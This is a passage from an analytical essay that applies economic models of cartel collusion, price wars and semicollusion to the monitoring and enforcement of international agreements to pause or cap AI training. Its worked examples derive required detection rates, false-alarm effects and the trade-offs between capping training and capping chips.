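so a firm at its peak expects more from fighting than from an equal share of the cartel's profit. If this is true for every possible number of firms, and they are patient enough, they start a price war almost immediately and continue until at most one remains. This happens in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no firm could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

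Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a month, two colluding firms also earn 10 between them, and a firm at its strongest wins 70% of price wars. Fighting is then worth about 7 to a strong and very patient firm, so it won't accept 5. Its weaker rival would offer it 7 to avoid a war. But strength changes, and once the rival became the stronger firm, it would want 7 of the 10 for itself. The strong firm foresees that its rival will break any such promise, so it attacks while it has the advantage.

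Something like this happened in the 1820s, when steamboat companies fought over the route between New Jersey and Manhattan. Wiseman recounts that the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point charged passengers nothing and gave them dinner. The competing Exchange Line had far less money and collapsed.

Impatience can prevent such a war, because an impatient firm gives more weight to the losses during the fighting and less to the monopoly profits afterwards. Patience also, as usual, makes a quick gain from undercutting less attractive. Wiseman constructs one example in which a higher δ makes collusion possible and another in which it makes collusion impossible.

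The threat of new competitors can also help sustain collusion. A newcomer may be willing to take on a monopolist because it has a reasonable chance of surviving the price war, but it would have much less chance against several established firms acting together. When entry is possible and firms are patient, Wiseman therefore finds an equilibrium in which a group of firms colludes and jointly keeps newcomers out.

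Collusion also survives more easily when two firms together can earn much more than one can alone. If the two together earn 50% more than a monopolist, a firm needs more than a 75% chance of winning before it prefers war. In an example of this kind, Wiseman finds that three levels of strength are enough for a firm to reach such a chance if starting the war weakens the aggressor no faster than its victim. If it weakens the aggressor ten times as fast, there must be 15 levels.

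Wiseman suggests that his model also applies to countries whose military strength shifts over time, with actual wars taking the place of price wars. To apply it to a cheater under a restraint agreement, suppose restraint is worth 10 a month to each party, as in the worked example, and permanent dominance would be worth 20. A patient cheater would then prefer an all-out contest once its chance of winning passed 50%. If dominance were worth 12, the chance would have to exceed 83%, and if dominance were worth 10 or less, the cheater would never start a contest. These figures leave out the damage from the contest itself, which could be the main consideration between nuclear powers.

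Under the condition for detection, cheating is much less tempting if the lead it produces fades, but in Wiseman's model a firm attacks because it expects its advantage to shrink. If a lead in AI could force the other parties out of the race permanently, a cheater whose lead had a half-life of four months would have to use it quickly. A rival that discovered the lead would face the most danger in the first few months, before it had begun to catch up.

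Giving the stronger side more might keep the peace. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms can't sustain an equal split, but they can collude if whichever is stronger at the time gets 90% of the profit. This works only while both can see who is stronger, which is harder after covert training. Wiseman thinks the tendency to fight probably persists when firms can't see each other's strength, though he doesn't prove it.

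### Whether the loser can recover

Fagart's thesis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about patience. His firms choose both capacity and output each period. They can sell capacity back for less than they paid, so expanding is partly reversible, and they cannot go bankrupt. He proves a folk theorem. As δ approaches 1, the firms can sustain essentially every division of profit that they could sustain if capacity were free, including one that gives them almost the whole monopoly profit. Neither their starting capacities nor the prices of capacity affect the result, because a very patient firm can spread the cost of a plant over so many periods that it hardly matters.

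Fagart proves this only for a version in which firms choose from a finite list of capacities and quantities, though the steps between them can be arbitrarily small. He also acknowledges that a result about infinitely patient firms does not establish what happens at any particular δ.

Fagart's and Wiseman's models differ on whether a firm that falls behind can recover. In Fagart's model, a firm that starts with too little capacity can buy more, so its starting position stops mattering as it becomes more patient. Wiseman explains that folk theorems for games with changing conditions depend on this. In his own model, a bankrupt firm has no future profits to lose and can no longer punish other firms.

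Even if the victims can recover, they must also choose to punish the cheater. Fagart shows this with a simple version of grim trigger, in which two firms keep their capacities small and return to ordinary competition if either expands. In some cases the cheater expands and its rival does nothing, because the rival's own capacity still suits it, as in the example with 3,000 and 6,000 units. More patience then makes collusion harder, since a patient cheater is more willing to pay for the extra capacity.

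To get the full benefit of the folk theorem, the victims would have to temporarily build more capacity than suits them, and the equilibrium would have to reward them for it. This also explains why Fagart's theorem doesn't contradict Feuerstein and Gersbach's result. They consider only grim trigger and capital that firms cannot get rid of, while Fagart's theorem covers any strategy and allows firms to sell capacity.

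The number of parties may also matter. In Fagart's numerical examples with a δ of 0.7, his test for collusion usually fails with two firms and sometimes succeeds with three or four. He suggests that more firms can inflict a harsher punishment. The test is only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that two firms can't collude.

Firms can also collude by postponing investment, which is the closest of these arrangements to a pause in AI training. *The Dynamics of Industry Investments* covers firms that build large, durable plants as a market grows. The firms race to invest at first, and build the first plant sooner than is best for society. Once both own capacity, they can tacitly agree to delay the next round. Rivals in AI might therefore still reach a new agreement after a breach if each side has a substantial capability stock, but might not if the breach leaves the victim with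 almost nothing.

Fagart's firms can sell their plants, but nobody can sell back AI know-how, so a cheater can't easily undo its own gain. The others can still recover by catching up. Open-weight developers have stayed within a few months of the leading laboratories, which suggests that the others could catch up if nobody stopped them. But a cheater might use its model to stop them, for instance by sabotaging their data centres, or might speed up its own research so much that they never closed the gap.

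A party that has discovered covert training therefore needs to judge how close the cheater is to being able to keep others out. If the cheater is far from that, the party can catch up, but the cheater will suffer only if the party is willing to spend more on the race than its own immediate interest justifies. If the cheater is close, the threat of a long race does little to deter it, because it expects the race to be short.

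## Setting how quickly cheating must be found

The detection rates calculated so far assume that inspectors can err only by missing covert training. Inspectors can also accuse a party that complied, and such false alarms make the agreement worth less to everyone in it. How long discovery takes also matters, because a secret lead doesn't begin to shrink until somebody finds it.

### Why innocent firms start price wars

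*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members choose how much to produce. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a member cheats, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

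A firm that produces too much earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. The cartel holds if, for each firm, the profit from a little more output is no greater than the added risk of a price war multiplied by what the firm would lose in one.

If the terms are strict enough to deter cheating, no firm cheats, so every price war in the model follows a spell of weak demand. The firms know this but still fight. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, producing too much would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it.

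Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s worked roughly like this. In an illustration with numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and the price war that follows lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year.

A government would find this much harder than a railway did. It would have to resume a dangerous race over an alarm it privately believed to be false, because otherwise the other side would learn that alarms don't matter. The railways could also put their prices back up after ten weeks, but parties that had raced for a while would have more capable models when they returned to restraint. AI inspections would make responding easier in one way, because inspectors, unlike Green and Porter's firms, would usually know whom they were accusing, and the others could then respond to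 that party alone.

Firms may see even less than this. Green and Porter's firms see the price but not each other's output, while in Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) sales are public and prices are secret. In Garrod and Olczak's *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (2014), each firm sees only its own price and sales. Their model extends the fixed-capacity model by Compte and colleagues by letting the number of buyers vary from month to month.

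Suppose two firms can each serve 60 buyers, and the number of buyers averages 100 and stays between 95 and 105. When both firms comply, each sells at least 47.5 units. If one undercuts the other, the victim sells at most 45, because the cheater serves 60 of at most 105 buyers. A firm can therefore always tell from its own sales whether its rival has cheated.

Now suppose the number of buyers ranges from 92 to 108. If both firms comply, each may sell as few as 46 units, while the victim of a cheater may sell as many as 48. A firm that sells 47 therefore can't tell whether the other cheated. To deter cheating, the firms must fight whenever a firm's sales are 48 or lower. When both comply, this happens whenever there are 96 buyers or fewer, which is a quarter of the time if every number in the range is equally likely.

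Garrod and Olczak find that the required discount factor is

$$\delta \ge \frac{s}{1-g}$$

where s is the largest firm's share of total capacity and g is the chance that a month of full compliance sets off a price war. Here s is one half, so the required δ rises from 0.5 with perfect detection to 0.67. If the number of buyers ranges from 90 to 110, g is one half and the required δ is 1, so the firms can't collude however patient they are.

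Cheating by a small firm is harder to notice because it takes few customers from a larger rival. If the capacities are 90 and 30, the large firm can be certain whether it was undercut only if the number of buyers stays within about 3 of its average, compared with nearly 7 when the capacities are equal. A government that tried to infer covert training from its own losses would have a similar problem. It also might not know whether a rival's impressive new system came from covert training or from good use of a model the rival was allowed to keep.

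### Adding false alarms to the condition

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance per month that inspectors report cheating although everyone has complied. Under grim trigger a false finding ends the agreement just as a true one does. Write A for how much the agreement is worth to a party that complies, over and above racing. The party gains c − r this month, and with probability 1 − f the agreement survives into the next:

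$$A = (c-r) + \delta(1-f)A = \frac{c-r}{1-\delta(1-f)}$$

A month of covert training raises the chance of losing the agreement from f to p. Restraint therefore holds if

$$\frac{\delta(p-f)(c-r)}{1-\delta(1-f)} \ge V$$

which is the earlier condition when f is zero. In the worked example, where c − r is 4 and δ is 0.99, the agreement is worth 400 without false alarms and 201 when f is 1%. With a four-month half-life, V is 11.9 and the required detection rate rises from 3.0% to 7.0%. A party that expects a false alarm to wreck the agreement within a hundred months, on average, has less reason to protect it.

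Solving for p shows where the increase comes from:

$$p \ge \frac{(1-\delta)V}{\delta(c-r)} + f\left(1+\frac{V}{c-r}\right)$$

The first term is the detection rate required if there are no false alarms. At a four-month half-life, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by about four percentage points. This increase is larger when the lead lasts longer.

| How long the lead lasts | Required p, f = 0 | Required p, f = 0.5% | Required p, f = 1% | Required p, f = 2% |
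|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of four months | 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Half-life of twelve months | 7.7% | 12.0% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| Half-life of two years | 13.2% | 20.3% | 27.3% | 41.4% |
| Forever | 50.5% | 76.0% | Impossible | Impossible |

Patience helps less when there are false alarms, because a patient party values the agreement more but also expects a false alarm to end it eventually. At a four-month half-life, raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the required rate from 3.0% to 0.3% if inspectors never accuse the innocent. If f is 1%, the same increase cuts the rate only from 7.0% to 4.4%, and no amount of patience gets it below about 4.1%.

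The rate f covers the whole agreement, so if inspectors have a 0.2% chance each month of wrongly accusing any one party, f is about 1% for an agreement among five parties.

Grim trigger punishes forever, even when the alarm was false. Green and Porter's cartel instead fights a price war for a set time. Ending the race after T months divides the first term of the formula by 1 − δᵀ and leaves the second unchanged. With f at 1% and a race of five years, the required detection rate rises from 7.0% to 10.6%. But parties that keep the agreement receive an average payoff of 8.8 a month, compared with 8.0 under grim trigger and 10 if false alarms never happened. A two-year race raises the average to 9.3, but deterrence then requires a detection rate of 18.1%.

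### How much evidence should count as a finding

Inspectors can't choose p and f separately, because accepting weaker evidence catches more cheaters but also flags more innocent parties. Suppose they score each party monthly on how suspicious it looks. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 if the party complies and 1 if it is training covertly. The table shows the results of setting different minimum scores for a finding, with a four-month half-life and a δ of 0.99.

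| Score that counts as a finding | False alarms, f | Detection rate, p | Required p | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 15.9% | 50.0% | 66.2% | No |
| 2 or more | 2.3% | 15.9% | 12.1% | Yes |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% | No |

Inspectors will not deter cheating if they act only when nearly certain or if they act on every suspicion. Among the standards of evidence that do deter it, the parties would prefer the strictest, since it causes the fewest false alarms. In this example, that is a score of about 2.7, which gives a 4.5% chance of catching a cheater each month and wrongly ends the agreement once every 24 years on average. Real inspectors would not know the shape of these curves, so they would want to choose a standard well inside the range that deters cheating.

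Checking an alarm before acting on it can help more than moving the threshold. Suppose the first inspection has a detection rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The detection rate is just short of the 11.0% needed for deterrence, as shown in the table of required rates. A second, independent check then upholds nine out of ten true findings and one out of ten false ones. This lowers the detection rate to 9% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, at which deterrence requires a detection rate of only about 3.8%.

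The second check takes time, and a theoretical result makes the delay look harmless or even useful. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who get noisy signals about each other's effort. When the partners are patient, giving them their accumulated information sooner reduces the scope for cooperation. One reason delay might help is that people who wait can judge several months of evidence together instead of reacting to each bad month.

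But that is a repeated game, in which a cheater gains no lasting advantage while the evidence accumulates. A party that trained covertly would extend its lead in the meantime, so waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the others would still have time to respond.

An alarm also works better if every party knows about it. In Garrod and Olczak's model, a firm with very low sales sometimes knows for certain that a rival has cheated, but it can't punish the rival more severely for it. The cheater sells all it can make whatever the demand, so it can't tell whether its victim's sales were low enough to prove the cheating, and the two would not agree on which punishment was under way. Governments have a similar difficulty with private intelligence. Inspectors can avoid it by giving their findings to all the parties at the same time.

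### Finding training that has already ended

The condition with false alarms still assumes that a lead starts to fade at once. To drop that assumption, suppose a month's lead keeps its full value v until inspectors find it. From the month after that it fades as before, so what remains is worth V. Set f back to zero, and let U be the value of one month of covert training to the party that did it:

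$$U = v + \delta\left[pV + (1-p)N\right]$$

Here N is the value of the lead from next month onwards if nobody has found it. Restraint holds if the expected loss from discovery, δp(c − r)/(1 − δ), is at least U. In the worked example this loss is 396p.

If inspectors can detect covert training only while it is running, a cheater that isn't caught by the time training ends keeps its lead permanently. N is then v/(1 − δ), or 200, and the required p is the 34% calculated earlier.

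If inspectors can also find the hidden model later, the cheater is in the same position next month as it was this month. N equals U, and solving for U gives

$$U = \frac{v+\delta pV}{1-\delta(1-p)}$$

The required detection rate falls to 8.2% per month. At that rate, cheating goes undetected for about a year on average, and a month of covert training is worth about 33, compared with 200 if it is never found.

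| How long the lead lasts after discovery | Lead fades from the start | Inspectors can find it at any time | Inspectors can find it only during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of four months | 3.0% | 8.2% | 34% |
| Half-life of twelve months | 7.7% | 11.2% | 35% |
| Half-life of two years | 13.2% | 15.5% | 37% |
| Forever | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The 8.2% rate applies to a party that trains until inspectors catch it. A rate of about 0.5% would deter a party that trained for one month and then stopped, because it would run the same risk of being caught in every later month. But once a party has cheated, another month of training adds to its lead but, in this model, not to its risk, so it has no reason to stop. The detection rate therefore has to deter the whole programme. A larger programme is probably easier to find, and if so the required rate would be lower than 8.2%.

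Inspectors therefore need a mandate to search for past training as well as current training. A cartel in Green and Porter's model cannot detect past cheating this way, because each month's price reflects only that month's output. Covert training leaves a model behind, and an agreement can let inspectors keep searching for it for as long as it might exist. The required detection rate would rise from 8.2% back towards 34% if a rule barred them from investigating past years, or if they were much worse at finding old training than current training.

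False alarms raise these figures too. If f is 1% and inspectors can find a hidden model at any time, the required detection rate is 13.6%.

### How compute growth shortens the response

In all of these calculations, the cheater's monthly gain stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause in training. Each month of compliance leaves a potential cheater with more chips, so it could catch up faster if it broke the agreement.

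Gan's model follows a leading country and a follower. Capability runs from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. Its speed depends on how capable its models already are and on the computing power it devotes to research, and quadrupling that power doubles the speed. Computing power doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind, and at first 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. Several of these numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes them as illustrative.

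During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed. If the follower breaks out at the start, it catches up with the halted leader in 12 months. If it breaks out after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Gan calls the time the other side has to act the response window. A requirement that inspectors find cheating within ten months is good enough at the start, but a year later that deadline would fall after the follower had overtaken the leader.

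He then asks when both countries would sign. The leader proposes a monitoring rate m, in findings per month, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m up front and secretly decides whether to pause or advance. If one country advances, monitoring exposes it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

His payoffs of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a successful breakout combine several guesses. Each country values its own survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that learns of a breakout and keeps pausing gets only 0.6, so it prefers to restart.

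A country that breaks out gains 2.2 over racing if it succeeds and nothing if the others catch it in time, while complying gains it 1.5. Deterrence requires

$$e^{-mw} \times 2.2 \le 1.5 \quad\text{or}\quad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

This is the lower bound on monitoring. The upper bound is the most the countries will pay for, 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. As the window shrinks, the lower bound rises towards the upper bound.

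| Months of compliance | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The bounds meet in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter a breakout gives each country a lower payoff than the 1.0 it would get from racing. In the AI Futures Project's own plan, the United States and China would pause for five years.

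Changing some inputs moves the date a long way. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before it ends. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the date moves to month 25.5. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9, which is one argument for limiting chips as well as training.

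Slow responses also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. A second check on each alarm would presumably delay the response in the same way, so a month spent avoiding a false alarm could shorten the agreement by about four months.

When countries have similar computing power, there is less time to find cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries would never sign an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but they would at half that cost. In the earlier case of two equal countries, where a lead must reach a year's worth of progress to be decisive, the agreement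 can last until month 12.4.

There are reasons to treat the dates themselves with caution, as Gan does. The game covers one round of decisions, so it leaves out the value of future cooperation that holds a cartel together. Repeated renewal could make agreement easier. The game also leaves out false alarms. Monitoring in the model finds either a real breakout or nothing, so a higher m costs money but never breaks up an agreement that everyone is keeping.

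In the game, the halted leader suffers a strategic loss if the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. The example therefore fits a world where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since this follower wouldn't gain from breaking out if only finishing first mattered.

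The threat to restart may not be credible either. In the scenario behind Gan's numbers, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So the more dangerous a race is, the more the parties gain from an agreement, but the less credible their main threat becomes.

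### Deterring a breakout or preventing it

At the deterrent rate of 0.032 findings a month, a country that broke out anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. To hold that chance below some level b, monitoring must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/b)}{w}$$

If b is 5% and the window is 12 months, the required rate is 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the deterrent rate. The average time to a finding drops from 31 months to four. After two years of compliance, the window shrinks to 5.7 months, and the same standard requires 0.52 findings a month.

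The countries in the example wouldn't pay for 0.25 findings a month, because that much monitoring costs each of them 6.7 and each gains only 1.5 from the whole agreement. The price of monitoring would have to fall by nearly 80% before they accepted it. They would buy at most 0.056 findings a month, and 51% of breakouts would still succeed. At that rate, keeping successful breakouts to 5% would take a response window of 54 months, which is longer than the pause.

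Deterrence doesn't stop a reckless government or one that misjudges the odds. If one successful breakout could give a party permanent control, prevention may be worthwhile even when such governments are unlikely.

Besides costing more money, monitoring strict enough to prevent a breakout produces more false alarms. Suppose inspections produce false findings a tenth as often as they would produce true ones if a party were cheating. Over a 36-month pause that everyone kept, monitoring at the deterrent rate would have an 11% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At the stricter standard of 0.25 findings a month, the chance is 59%. If every alarm restarted the race, the stricter standard would probably end the agreement early even if no party cheated. Inspectors who search hard enough to prevent a breakout would therefore need a way to check findings in much less time than the response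 window.

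## Choosing whether to limit training, chips or both

An agreement could cap training runs, the chips used for training, or both. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a breakout becomes faster. This is a reason to cap chips too, but chip caps also have drawbacks. A cap on training alone resembles a cartel that fixes prices but lets its members build as much capacity as they like. Economists call this semicollusion, because the members collude on one choice while competing on another.

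### Why cartels fix prices and leave capacity free

*Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of this research, says one reason cartels choose to agree on price is that rivals can usually see each other's prices and change their own quickly, so they can spot a breach and respond to it. *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986) adds that firms take time to adjust their capacity, so a firm that held back investment could be too small to compete if the agreement collapsed.

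For AI, ease of observation instead favours limiting chips, because training happens inside a data centre, while inspectors can follow chips from the factory. But limiting chips still risks leaving a party with too few if the agreement fails, because acquiring more would take longer than lifting a limit on training.

### Why competition in capacity need not break the agreement

In Fershtman and Muller's model, each firm builds up capital, such as plant, reputation or technical skill, that wears out at a steady rate. The firms bargain continuously over the price and their market shares, and a firm with more capital gets better terms. If any firm leaves the agreement, they all compete from then on.

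Write K for the firms' capital stocks, π for a firm's profit when they compete, φ for the extra profit the agreement brings it, and C(I) for the cost of investing at rate I. While the agreement lasts, the firm earns

$$\pi(K) + \varphi(K) - C(I)$$

and afterwards it earns π(K) − C(I). Each firm chooses an investment plan for both situations and a date on which to leave, which may be never.

Fershtman and Muller argue that no firm wants to leave first. Each extra unit of capital costs more the faster a firm invests, so the firm spreads its investment over time and has no reason to change its spending suddenly on a date it chose itself. Its capital and investment spending are therefore the same just before and just after it leaves, and the only change is that it loses φ. It would do better to stay a little longer, and the same is true on every later date.

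So the agreement lasts forever in one equilibrium but ends in others. If each of two firms plans to leave in month 12, neither gains by planning to stay longer, because the other will end the agreement then anyway.

To choose between these equilibria, Fershtman and Muller use a refinement, an extra test for equilibria. They call a set of strategies globally absorbing if a firm can do at least as well with a strategy inside the set as with one outside it, whatever its rivals do. The strategies that wait at least until month 12 form such a set, because a firm never gains by leaving first. So do the strategies that wait at least until month 24, and the firm can keep narrowing its choice until only the strategies in which it never leaves remain. An equilibrium passes the test only if every firm's strategy belongs to this smallest set, so the agreement lasts forever in every equilibrium that passes.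 A firm that plans never to leave loses nothing if its rival leaves in month 12, and it gains if its rival stays.

The model has no uncertainty, and firms react to a breach instantly, so nobody can profit from secret cheating. Fershtman and Muller chose this setting to isolate the effect of competition in capital. Applied to AI, their result suggests that a race to acquire chips would not by itself destroy a cap on training, but it does not establish that the cap would survive covert training.

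### When partial collusion leaves everyone worse off

A lasting agreement can still be bad for its members. Fershtman and Gandal (1994) found in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* that colluding on price can lower firms' overall profits because the firms compete harder in capacity or research. Steen and Sørgard describe the capacity version, in which two firms first build capacity, then agree on the monopoly price and divide sales in proportion to capacity.

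Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the firms' combined sales in thousands of units. Production costs nothing, and each unit of capacity costs $10.

| Arrangement | Capacity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on capacity and price | 30,000 | $40 | $900,000 |
| Collude on price only | 62,500 | $50 | $625,000 |
| Collude on both | 22,500 | $55 | $1,012,500 |

Firms that collude only on price each sell 25,000 units and leave 60% of their capacity idle. Each builds the extra capacity to claim a larger share of sales, but neither gains share because both do it. If the cost of capacity fell to $5 per unit, each firm would build twice as much and still earn $625,000, while firms that competed instead would earn about $1 million.

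The firms can't avoid overbuilding by promising at the start not to fix prices. Steen and Sørgard explain that once the capacity exists, fixing the price is always more profitable than competing, so nobody would believe the promise. Cartels in German coal and Norwegian cement that shared out sales by capacity overbuilt in this way. Symeonidis (2024) finds in *Unprofitable Cartels* that the end of legal price-fixing in Britain also had no significant overall effect on long-run profitability, which suggests that collusion had not earned those industries much.

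A training cap that doesn't limit chips could produce the same waste. Each party would buy chips partly to bargain for better terms and partly to be ready if the agreement failed. In Fershtman and Muller's model, firms overbuild when a firm's gain from the agreement rises with its own capital. Drafters can weaken that link by not setting training allowances in proportion to chips, but they probably can't remove it. In a model by Osborne and Pitchik that Steen and Sørgard describe, firms bargain over shares with no fixed rule and still overbuild, because spare capacity makes their threats more effective.

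Extra competition isn't always harmful. In the numerical model of Fershtman and Pakes, an industry that can collude offers more and better products, often at higher prices, and its customers are better off overall. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, let some of each firm's research benefit its rivals, and found that collusion on output could leave producers and consumers both better off or both worse off. If a training cap moved spending into safety research that everyone could use, the parties might welcome the shift, but a shift into more efficient training methods would undermine the cap.

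Fershtman and Gandal's result is hard to reconcile with Fershtman and Muller's conclusion that total profits are higher under the agreement even after paying for the extra capital. Fershtman and Muller's proof allows rivals to invest differently after a firm leaves, but it doesn't appear to count the firm's gain if its rivals then build less. If that is a real gap, a party to a training cap might leave just to end an expensive build-up of chips.

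### How extra chips raise the required detection rate

Extra chips also make covert training faster. In the earlier example, a six-month covert run that produced a permanent lead required a detection rate of 6.8% a month, assuming an interrupted run is worth nothing. A cheater that doubles its chips can finish a run of the same size in three months.

For a run of n months, let q be δ(1 − p), which combines one month's discounting with the chance of escaping notice that month. Restraint holds if

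$$\frac{\delta p(c-r)}{1-\delta}\left(1+q+\dots+q^{n-1}\right) \ge q^{n-1}V$$

The left side is the expected loss from discovery in any month of the run. The right side is the value of the lead, discounted for the chance that the others interrupt the run and for the time it takes to finish. The table uses the payoffs from the worked example and δ = 0.99.

| Length of covert run | Required p, permanent lead | Chance of detecting the run at that rate | Required p, half-life of four months |
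|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 6.8% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 14.2% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1 month | 50.5% | 50.5% | 3.0% |

Doubling the chips roughly doubles the required detection rate. The cheater would lose about twice as much from the agreement ending as it would gain from a permanent lead, so the others need to catch about one in three of the runs that last three months or more. A shorter run gives them fewer months to catch it. They need to catch about half of one-month runs, because in this model detection in a run's last month comes too late to stop the cheater from gaining the lead.

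If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a run that took a year when the parties signed would take three months a year later, and the required detection rate would rise from 3.3% to 14.2%. With the bell curves used earlier, accepting weaker evidence to raise the detection rate from 6.8% to 14.2% would also raise the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 1.9% a month. A compliant party could then expect a false accusation about every four years instead of every 13, and the extra alarms would raise the required detection rate further.

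The problem is less severe for two reasons. Extra chips shorten the final training run more than the research before it. Gan assumes that research speed only doubles when computing power quadruples. Doubling the chips would then cut a six-month programme to about four months and raise the required detection rate to 10.4%. A run on twice as many chips may also be easier to notice. If inspectors were twice as likely to spot it each month, the detection rate would rise from 6.8% to 13.6%, almost enough to cancel the effect.

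### Agreeing to invest less

Parties could instead limit the investment itself. Economists have studied tacit versions of this, in which firms hold back without a formal agreement. *Collusion and dynamic (under-) investment in quality* (Nocke, 2007) considers firms that underinvest in quality in an industry that has already reached a given level of development. Quality is closer to the capability of an AI model than factory capacity is. *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion* (Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux, 2011) considers two firms that add large, permanent units of capacity while the market grows unpredictably.

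In Boyer and colleagues' model, as in the earlier model of firms building plants for a growing market, firms race at first and can hold back together only once both own capacity. Investing first gives a firm no overall advantage, because it moves so early that both firms end up with the same value. When the firms hold back, they later build at the same time, so a rush of construction can follow a successful period of restraint. An agreement to cap chips might end the same way, with every party building as soon as the cap expires.

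Postponing investment can maximise the two firms' combined profits only if they are the same size. Firms of different sizes can still gain from it, but less than if they could commit to a joint plan. This is a problem for an agreement between a leader and a follower in AI.

A lower interest rate, faster expected growth and more volatile demand all make postponement possible in more situations. In Boyer and colleagues' model, the market grows and each firm can see the other's capacity. Gan finds that faster growth in computing power shortens an agreement, but in that model the means of cheating grow and monitoring may miss the cheater. Growth in the value of AI might therefore help an agreement last while growth in chip stocks undermines it.

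The investment game eventually ends, once the firms have all the capacity they will ever want. After that, they can no longer punish each other by building more. A temporary chip cap has a similar weakness as its expiry approaches, because each party has less future cooperation to lose.

### Why fast depreciation can start a race

In the worked example, shortening a lead's half-life from twelve months to four makes cheating less rewarding and lowers the required detection rate from 7.7% to 3.0%. But Besanko and colleagues found that high depreciation promotes preemption races, in which each firm overbuilds, hoping its rival will give up.

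The model has two firms that sell nearly identical products and add or remove capacity in large units. If the firms can sell capacity for about a third of its cost, they keep building while their capacities are equal, and total capacity passes six units by about the fifth period. Then one firm gains an advantage and both shrink, the leader to three units and the other to one. If the firms can never get rid of capacity, they build gradually towards three units each. They don't race because each foresees that a race would leave both with excess capacity and low prices.

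Depreciation removes that deterrent. When Besanko and colleagues gave each firm a 10% chance each period of losing a unit of capacity, the race returned even though the firms could not sell capacity. Any excess would wear away, so overbuilding was a less costly mistake.

Depreciation therefore reduces V, the value of the cheater's lead, but it may also raise r, the payoff from racing, by making the costs of a race temporary. In the worked example, r would have to rise from 6 to about 8.4 to cancel the benefit of the shorter half-life. The lead itself fades in that example, whereas in the preemption race individual units wear out but the winner stays ahead, partly by keeping extra capacity in case it loses some. AI chips could become obsolete within a few years without weakening the position of a party that had used them to drive others out of the race.

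Parties may also be more likely to race for capacity if they can easily put it to another use. Besanko and colleagues suggest that British brickmakers avoided races because a kiln may collapse if its owner shuts it down and relights it. North American newsprint producers, who could convert their machines to make other papers, did race. A data centre is more like a newsprint machine, since its owner can use the chips to run existing models or rent them out. Overbuilding is therefore less risky, so the parties may still race for chips if they cap only training.

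Whether firms race can also depend on what they expect of each other. Under some conditions, the same industry has one equilibrium with a race and another without. If each firm believes that only one can prosper, both build aggressively and the belief comes true. Even a chip cap that restricts the parties only slightly might therefore help, by convincing each that the others don't intend to dominate.

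### Which agreement gives a cheater the smallest head start

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways of enforcing limits on AI. Both rely on a proposed security processor, attached to AI chips, that could prove how an owner had used them. Under a verification agreement, the processors only report how the chips are used, and the parties retaliate against violations. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips will not run forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires the consent of all or most parties.

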